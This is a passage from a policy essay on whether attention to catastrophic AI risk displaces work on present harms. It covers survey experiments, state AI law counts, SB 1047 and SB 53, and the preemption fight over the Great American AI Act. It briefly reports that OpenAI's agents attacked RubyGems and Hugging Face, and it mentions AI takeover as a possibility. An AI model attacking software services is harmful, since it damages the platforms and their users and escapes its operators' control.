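| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and some would look significant by chance.

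Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall, but this one narrowly misses statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the third study, calculated from its unadjusted p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall that large. However, the third study wasn't an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and people rated every statement instead of one from each category. A small effect on perceived impact is therefore still possible.

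In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

We can't infer much about legislators or budgets from these results, because survey respondents can give every risk the top rating, while a committee has to choose which hearings to hold. The first two studies also asked people to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but the article's test of distraction uses the ratings. The participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. Hoes herself drew a cautious conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to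 present problems".

The study prompted Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of extinction forecasts, to say publicly that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distracting individuals, which the experiments test, and distracting the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thought that neither had happened. He thought campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

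Talk of extinction may also attract too little public attention to displace much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the famous open letters, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy groups that also want action on catastrophic risks, and they recommend campaigning on everyday harms as a way to get it. If that works, concern about existing harms increases attention to the new risk.

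They also point out that officials and lobbyists mostly decide what happens on issues the public cares little about. On those issues, surveys of the public are a poor guide to whether one risk takes attention from another, because the scarce resource is the time of a few hundred people in government.

### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists call a general version of the distraction hypothesis the finite pool of worry. It holds that people have limited emotional resources, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of this hypothesis because it gave almost everyone something new to worry about.

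Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had diminished, and the respondents considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. Concern might have risen without the pandemic, so the survey can't rule out some effect. But if a pandemic that closed schools and offices didn't much reduce concern about the climate, a few headlines about AI seem unlikely to use up people's concern about bias.

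Other results suggest that one risk can draw attention away from another. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about the climate, online discussion of it and attention to news about it all fell during the pandemic. It also cites evidence that climate worry falls during armed conflicts, and it describes the research as mixed. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* sets out a rival hypothesis, affect generalization, in which worry about one threat increases worry about others. In Alexander's terms, this would make worries complements rather than substitutes.

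Some of the conflict may come from confusing worry with attention. A newspaper that fills its front page with pandemic news has less room for climate change, but its readers can still worry about both. If so, one risk is more likely to displace another where space or time is fixed, as on a front page or a legislature's calendar.

### Legislative time

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, who have studied for decades how governments divide their attention, argue that committees and agencies can deal with many problems in parallel, but a government's top leaders can take up only a few at once. In their account, this is why most policies change very little for years and then occasionally change a great deal. This suggests that a bill's displacement share depends on how much attention it needs from top leaders. A technical bill that a committee settles by itself may displace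 almost nothing, while one that needs weeks of the leadership's time may push out another major bill.

Only a small part of American states' law-making on AI concerns catastrophic risk. One would expect a larger part if that risk were crowding out present harms. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 AI laws that states had enacted by late November 2025, out of 1,136 bills, compared with 99 out of 635 in 2024. Sixty-five of the 136 dealt with deepfakes and 19 with governments' own use of AI. California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, was the first state law of its kind, and New York enacted a second by the end of the year. The University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) sorted introduced bills by theme, and the most common themes were governance of the public sector (223 bills),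 consumer protection (113), transparency (91), child safety (72), and biometrics and deepfakes (64).

The pattern continued in 2026. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, including 14 on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The only provision on frontier models in these laws was a narrow one in Connecticut to protect whistleblowers, though the Illinois legislature had passed a broader bill. By October, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois had laws to oversee such models.

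These counts overlap only roughly, because each organisation defines an AI law differently. They are also a poor measure of legislators' time, because a state can pass ten deepfake bills in the time it takes to argue about one bill on frontier models.

However, Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad legal protection against algorithmic discrimination, the present harm that critics of extinction talk mention most often. Colorado passed the leading law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a weaker one based on notice and disclosure. The details of this change don't fit the distraction hypothesis, although the timing does. Engine attributes the change to sustained legal and political pressure, including a lawsuit that the federal Justice Department joined and a court order that paused enforcement. Colorado's legislators also spent two more sessions arguing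 about the law, so they had not forgotten about discrimination.

Federal pressure may also explain which issues other states worked on. A December 2025 executive order against state AI laws said that child safety and data centres should be left to the states, and Brennen notes that states then legislated heavily on both.

The states with laws on frontier models have also stayed active on present harms. New York's Senate passed a broad bill against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, after the state enacted its frontier law. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a single session in which California's legislature passed bills on chatbots, health care, independent audits and employers who let software decide whom to fire. This may only mean that large, Democratic states pass more laws of every kind. But if much of the attention to frontier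 risks were taken from present harms, states would find it harder to act on both.

Displacement is most plausible in Congress, because it passes so few laws on AI. But its main recent one, the Take It Down Act of 2025, addresses a present harm. It requires websites to remove intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a request. By mid-2026 Congress had not passed any broader law on AI, so no law on catastrophic risk had displaced one on bias.

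A bill can take up time even if it fails, and combining subjects may slow all of them. Engine complains that the White House's March 2026 proposals for a federal framework tied fairly simple AI policies to contentious questions about children's online safety. If that delays the framework, attention to an existing harm will have held up work on newer risks, the reverse of what the Distraction Argument predicts.

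## How the argument has been used in AI policy

In AI policy, officials, companies and campaigners have mostly compared present and future harms to ask that present harms be given priority, or to oppose a particular bill.

### The 2023 summit

On 1 November 2023, as the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London. She warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons that could endanger millions of people, and called for global action against them. Then she turned to harms already happening: a faulty algorithm removes an old man from his health plan, a woman's abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and biased face recognition puts a young father in prison. In each case she asked whether the harm was not existential for the people affected.

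Harris concluded that governments should address the "full spectrum" of AI risk. This gives no reason to do less about bioweapons, so it isn't an argument against regulating a new risk. It requires only that present harms deserve effort too, and her examples support that. Her questions about what is "existential" might suggest that the two kinds of harm are similar in size, but she gave no evidence for this and her conclusion doesn't depend on it. In the same speech she announced draft rules for the government's own use of AI, an American institute to test advanced models, and the ten foundations' $200 million for work on present harms.

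Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, came closer to the usual argument. He said that week that speculative and sometimes futuristic predictions should not crowd out more immediate challenges, such as AI-generated content in the next year's elections. He concluded that policymakers should deal with the immediate challenges first. He asserted that attention to speculative risks takes attention away from immediate challenges. The summit's agenda gave this claim some support, though later survey experiments found little sign of such an effect on the public. He didn't argue that the attention would do more good if it went to elections.

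His example was also partly a forecast. In December 2024 Clegg reported that AI content had made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on Meta's services around that year's major elections. Precautions may have helped, but the immediate problem was smaller than many people had feared. Meta also had a commercial interest in the debate, because rules on advanced models might have stopped it from continuing to publish the weights of its models.

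### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that didn't comply.

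Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener that August to oppose the bill. She complained that it concentrated on extreme misuse and hypothetical existential risks, and largely ignored demonstrated harms such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. She also feared it would damage open models and research.

The complaint about neglected harms counts against SB 1047 only if the bill displaced work on those harms. It seems to have displaced little, since Governor Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, several of them on deepfakes. Lofgren's worry about open models is a better objection because it concerns the bill's effects. Its weight depends partly on the marginal risk of those models.

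Newsom's veto message of 29 September 2024 also drew a more limited conclusion than people sometimes suppose. He agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His objections were to this particular measure:

- It singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security.
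- It ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model.
- It might hold back useful innovation.
- It didn't rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

None of these reasons requires the existing harm to be larger than the new risk. The first is partly about how much harm the bill would prevent. If small models are just as dangerous, a rule on large ones prevents less harm, but it can still be worth having. A false sense of security would be a side effect of the bill, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would occur.

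The second reason comes closest to the argument about existing harms, because the systems that make critical decisions about people are the ones with a record of discrimination. Regulating AI according to where it is used makes sense for hiring or health insurance. It works less well for the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, since someone who wants help with a weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot at home. The third and fourth reasons are legitimate, but how much they count against the bill depends on its costs, and the message contains no estimate of those.

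### SB 53 and the laws signed with it

Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, the next year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was part of a wider change after the fight over SB 1047, as state bills on frontier models came to rely more on transparency and less on liability. The law requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

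In the net-gain test, the change lowers the costs of the rule, but the rule probably also prevents less harm directly. A company can comply with a disclosure law without making its models safer. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which met the California requirement with a minimal document that described its practices in general terms.

Newsom signed laws on several present harms at about the same time. Daily Journal's *California pushes back as Congress tries to preempt state AI law* reports that one of these laws, SB 243, includes a reporting requirement for cases where people discuss self-harm with chatbots. Others cover deepfake pornography and chatbots that pose as doctors.

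Newsom vetoed two other bills. AB 1064 would have sharply restricted children's access to chatbots, and industry groups and others had complained that it was too broad. The other bill would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. He did not argue in either case that frontier risks were more important or had used up the state's time. The bills' supporters had been competing with employers and technology companies rather than with SB 53.

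### What the Great American AI Act would have preempted

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its two central parts were federal oversight of frontier models and preemption, under which federal law would override some state laws.

The oversight would have applied mainly to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), these companies would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of property damage. Federally licensed private auditors would have checked each company twice a year. Companies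 would have had to report serious incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours, and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

The preemption clause would have barred states from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing its training objectives, training it, and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause would not have preempted laws that apply generally, common law remedies, or laws on the use or deployment of AI. The preemption would have ended after three years.

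The sponsors disagreed with their critics about which laws this covered. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) listed a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking as preempted. It described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but as Roll Call noted, the bill made no distinction between the two words. (A report in the Washington Examiner that the Illinois law would survive seems to be a mistake.)

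Charlie Bullock, an AI law researcher who specialises in catastrophic risk, thought the clause applied much more broadly. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replied that he had overlooked the word "model". The table compares the two readings.

| State law | Subject | Bullock | *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Preempted | Preempted |
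| California AB 2013 | Summaries of training data | Almost certainly preempted | Probably preempted in part |
| Colorado SB 189 | Automated decisions about people | Almost certainly preempted | Mostly survives |
| Texas TRAIGA | AI built to make child abuse images or illegal deepfakes, among other things | Almost certainly preempted | Survives |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Safety of children who use chatbots | Unclear | Survives |

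Bullock expected courts to consider what a law does as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling certain meat worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which the state had no power to regulate. By the same reasoning, if a company could obey a chatbot law only by changing how it trained the model, a court might treat the law as a rule on development.

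*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* answers that the draft defined a model as the set of learned weights, and a chatbot or a hiring tool is a system built around one. Most state laws regulate the systems, and the draft expressly preserved laws on systems that incorporate a deployed model. Idaho's law, for instance, requires disclosures, protection for children and a procedure for suicidal users. A chatbot company can provide these with filters, account settings and human reviewers, without retraining the model. The law also shields the model's developer from liability for what another company's chatbot does. Texas's attorney general can't seek civil penalties for a system that hasn't been deployed.

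This reply is mostly convincing about existing laws but less reassuring about future ones. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a paper by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that nobody can fix a biased model in the application built on top of it, and that the evidence of discrimination often exists only in the developer's records. A state could still have barred employers from using a hiring tool that fails a bias test, since that is a rule on use. But it might have been unable to make the developer test the model or keep the records before release.

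Bullock points out that no earlier preemption law used the phrase "specifically regulating". The courts would therefore have had to decide what it meant, and that uncertainty is itself a drawback.

### A bill that could create its own trade-off

The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026) argued that Congress should advance bills on privacy, AI-generated scams, dangerous chatbots, surveillance pricing and data centres instead of the draft Act. This is the argument for dealing with X first, and it depends on displacement. The statement also raised a separate risk trade-off, objecting that the draft would in many cases stop states from protecting people from harms "they are actually experiencing".

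Two weeks later more than 130 groups, including trade unions, civil rights organisations and parents' groups, sent congressional leaders a letter. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they listed harms "already in the record": chatbots that had sexualized conversations with children and pushed some towards suicide, deepfakes of thousands of women and girls, and bias in hiring and medical care. They argued that development and deployment can't be separated in practice because companies make models safe mainly during training. Almost any rule about how an AI system must behave could therefore look like a rule on development.

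They were most worried about lawsuits. An attorney general with a small budget, facing years of litigation against some of the world's richest companies, might drop a case that the state would have won. The preemption clause could then weaken a law that it didn't legally cover. The letter gives a suggestive example from when California was considering AB 1064. Critics said that the bill would force companies to change how they train their models, although it dealt with deploying and operating chatbots.

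Other parts of the letter are weaker. The three-year clause about developing models was narrower than an earlier attempt at preemption, though the groups deny this. The moratorium that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 began as a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The letter also cites state laws that require self-driving cars to be able to obey traffic rules before they may operate, but those look like rules on use, which the draft preserved.

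The groups called several of the oversight provisions worthwhile, counted cyberattacks and biological weapons among the dangers, and wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed, so they were not arguing against regulating frontier AI. The signatories included the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so the dispute was not between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about catastrophe. It was not between the parties either. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter".

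The first of supporters' two main arguments was that rules should be uniform. Representative Erin Houchin warned that fifty different state laws would help China overtake the United States and do little for consumers (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The two sponsors wrote in a joint article that people's protection should not depend on their "zip code" (quoted in DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Uniform rules do save companies money, and a model built in California can do damage in Ohio. But the three frontier laws were already very similar, and a federal minimum would protect people in every state while still allowing states to set stricter rules.

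The second argument was that the federal government could do the job better. Bullock makes this case in the most detail, though he opposed the draft as written. Illinois requires audits of frontier companies but gives no agency explicit power to set detailed rules for them. Because each company chooses and pays its own auditor, he expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. The draft would have let a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), license auditors, police their conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for the agency, compared with the $15 million it then received. Bullock thinks that the country will need this expertise if AI becomes much more dangerous and that nobody can build it in a few months.

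The draft also addressed some existing harms. It would have doubled the maximum fine for certain financial crimes to $2 million, raised penalties when criminals used AI, and required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. These provisions would have been beneficial, but they would not have replaced the state laws the critics were worried about.

In the net-gain test, the state laws are part of the baseline for the new risk, and losing some of them could also add to existing harms. Suppose frontier AI would cause 100 expected deaths a year without any rules, 90 under the state frontier laws and 80 under the federal ones. The bill then prevents 10 deaths a year, not 20, because the state laws already prevent the other 10. If the loss of other state protections causes 15 deaths a year, the bill does more harm than good. If a narrower clause reduces that number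 to 2, the bill prevents 8 deaths a year on balance.

Nobody has real figures for any of these. The evidence for the second effect is weaker than the critics' list of documented harms suggests, because most existing laws on those harms would probably have survived. Bullock himself thought the greater loss would be the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. That concern is reasonable, but it is a forecast, so people who reject rules on AI catastrophe because there is no record of such harm can't consistently rely on it.

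The objection is strong for a different reason. The harmful clause could be separated from the rest of the draft. Banning asbestos brakes unavoidably means using other brakes, but auditing a company's safety plan doesn't require anyone to suspend a state law on children's chatbots. If Congress could have passed the oversight without the clause, the objection counted only against the clause. Supporters could reply that this wasn't politically possible. Obernolte had sought preemption for months before he found a Democrat to join him, and Bullock describes the draft as a bargain in which each sponsor gave something up. Even so, Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless the sponsors narrowed the preemption.

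On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which drew on the frontier part of the draft. According to an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, and would generally have left the deployment and use of AI to the states.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

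By early December, Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Transformer described them that month as the strongest AI bills yet.

| Proposal | Distinctive features |
|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
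| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The main objection to the June draft therefore doesn't apply to these bills. Under them, a state could pass a law to protect children from chatbots, or a frontier law stricter than the federal one. Opponents who still say the bills would hurt people suffering from existing harms need to show another way that would happen.

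The MONITOR Act could most plausibly worsen existing harms by delaying a model that improves medical research or finds security flaws before criminals do. The length of the delay would depend heavily on the regulator's staff. Discussing a separate proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement has force only if CAISI has the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors. A well-staffed regulator might therefore prevent more harm and cause less delay, but it would cost more and might recruit from agencies that work on older problems.

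Because the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, it would probably cause less delay but might also prevent less harm. The concern about delayed benefits applies most directly to the SAFE AI Act, which could limit growth in capabilities. However, most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time if the danger is growing quickly. An argument that succeeds against one of the three bills on these grounds may not apply to the others.

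Legislative time is harder to judge. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. That month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The bills were waiting for leaders to schedule votes, as Jones and Baumgartner's account would predict. If leaders will give AI only one day of debate, a frontier bill could displace a bill on scams. They could also combine the two, as the June draft did by including fines for fraud.

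### Existing laws, civil rights and resilience

Support for new laws grew quickly in September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher said publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and Hubinger backed him up. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) objected in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the magazine The American Prospect. They called the mood a mass panic, which they considered the worst setting for sound policy, and asked why anyone should panic instead of using existing laws. They also distrusted the companies' own calls to slow down, because OpenAI and Anthropic were spending enormous sums and an agreement among leading companies to moderate the pace could work as a cartel.

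People who appeal to existing laws argue that a new rule would prevent little because governments can already act. They aren't really comparing two harms. This is the right kind of argument, and it is plausible for some dangers. For example, competition law already covers cartels, and a company that lies to its customers about safety is already breaking consumer law.

The claim that existing law is enough is less plausible for a dangerous model that nobody has released yet. In June 2026, the government used export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock, who takes no position on whether the decision was wise, describes the legal authority as questionable and notes that the company had no due process. So existing law can stop a release, but it gives officials no regular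 procedure for deciding when to do so, and people who distrust both the companies and the government have reason to want one.

Events that Wimbish and Dayen mention in their own article also complicate the claim of panic. They cite newspaper reports that Anthropic had halted several efforts by scientists that could have led to biological weapons, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face, another software platform. These reports don't show that extinction is likely. But by then there was an early record of incidents for some of the new risks, so opponents could no longer dismiss all of them as hypothetical.

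Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts has focused more on present harms. His AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in 2024, would ban discrimination by algorithms in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and health care, and would require independent evaluations of these algorithms before and after companies deploy them. He has also pressed for stronger online privacy for children and fought the 2025 moratorium on state laws.

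This agenda doesn't require arguing against the regulation of catastrophic risks, and Markey has not used it that way. In 2023 he co-sponsored a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, and another to assess whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. One senator's record can't show how Congress as a whole divides its time, but the two kinds of bill can share methods. The outside evaluations in his civil rights bill resemble those that others have proposed for frontier models, so a regulator that learned to supervise one kind of auditor would find it easier to supervise the other.

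Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a third position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think how quickly people and organisations change will determine when most of the effects arrive. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it will end in superintelligence. They urge governments to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

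This claim is about measures, so it fits the net-gain test much better than a comparison of harms does. Resilience means being able to withstand and recover from damage, and many ways to improve it help with both old and new dangers, which largely removes the need to choose between X and Y. A hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal or a future AI agent. Better ventilation reduces ordinary infections as well as those from an engineered virus.

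But people may neglect a measure because it is expensive or doesn't work, so someone still has to estimate what the next dollar would achieve. Resilience would also do much less against a disaster that leaves nobody to recover, and the case for relying on it depends partly on the slow pace of change that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect. If they are right about the pace, governments have more time to correct mistakes and a stronger case for working on present harms first. Waiting becomes more dangerous if AI soon does most AI research and its effects spread faster than institutions can adapt. Because they are willing to consider that possibility, it is hard to use their essay as an argument for postponing all rules on frontier models.

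### When catastrophe is the reason to neglect present harms

Some people also make the reverse argument, that the new risk is so much larger than the existing harm that effort on the existing harm is a waste. In May 2023 a CNN interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, about earlier critics of the company such as Timnit Gebru. Hinton replied that their concerns weren't as "existentially serious" as the possibility that AI would become more intelligent than people and take over. He was comparing the harms and didn't say that anyone should ignore bias, so his remark alone doesn't support a conclusion about policy.

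Bostrom went further in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a 2013 paper about all threats to humanity's future. He wrote that altruism is too scarce to waste on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". He also argued that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction has enormous expected value, which supplies the missing premise about returns.

The same test applies when X and Y are exchanged. Suppose a rule on chatbots would prevent 20 suicides a year, and the same effort would prevent 2,000 expected deaths if all of it went to preventing catastrophe. The rule does more good unless more than 1 per cent of the effort would otherwise have gone to preventing catastrophe. The reversed argument can therefore be stronger than the original. If the return on preventing catastrophe really is a hundred times higher, diverting even a small share of the effort from it is enough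 to outweigh the rule's benefit.

The argument's weakness is the figure of 2,000, which combines a guess about the probability of a catastrophe with a usually less reliable guess about how much the extra effort would reduce it. Neither a large X nor a large Y guarantees a large return. If nobody knows what the next researcher or inspector could do to prevent an AI takeover, the return might be close to zero. The argument also proves too much, since it would count against spending on schools and hospitals as much as against work on biased algorithms. It applies better to Bostrom's donors, who can send their money anywhere, than to a state attorney general whose lawyers enforce consumer law.

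The British government has used a milder version of the argument. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would still address some present harms, through a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images. A narrow remit can be sensible for a small body of technical specialists, but this one would leave people less protected from bias if other regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, lacked the powers or staff to cover it.

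Some of this reasoning was also behind the Great American AI Act. Bullock reports that Trahan, who had strongly supported more oversight of AI, decided to back the bill after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. The danger was a good reason to want federal oversight, but it was not in itself a reason to suspend California's rule on training data, because suspending the rule would not make a cyberattack any less likely. Preemption could help only by winning votes for the oversight, and whether it would have won enough depended on Congress, not on how large a cyberattack might be.
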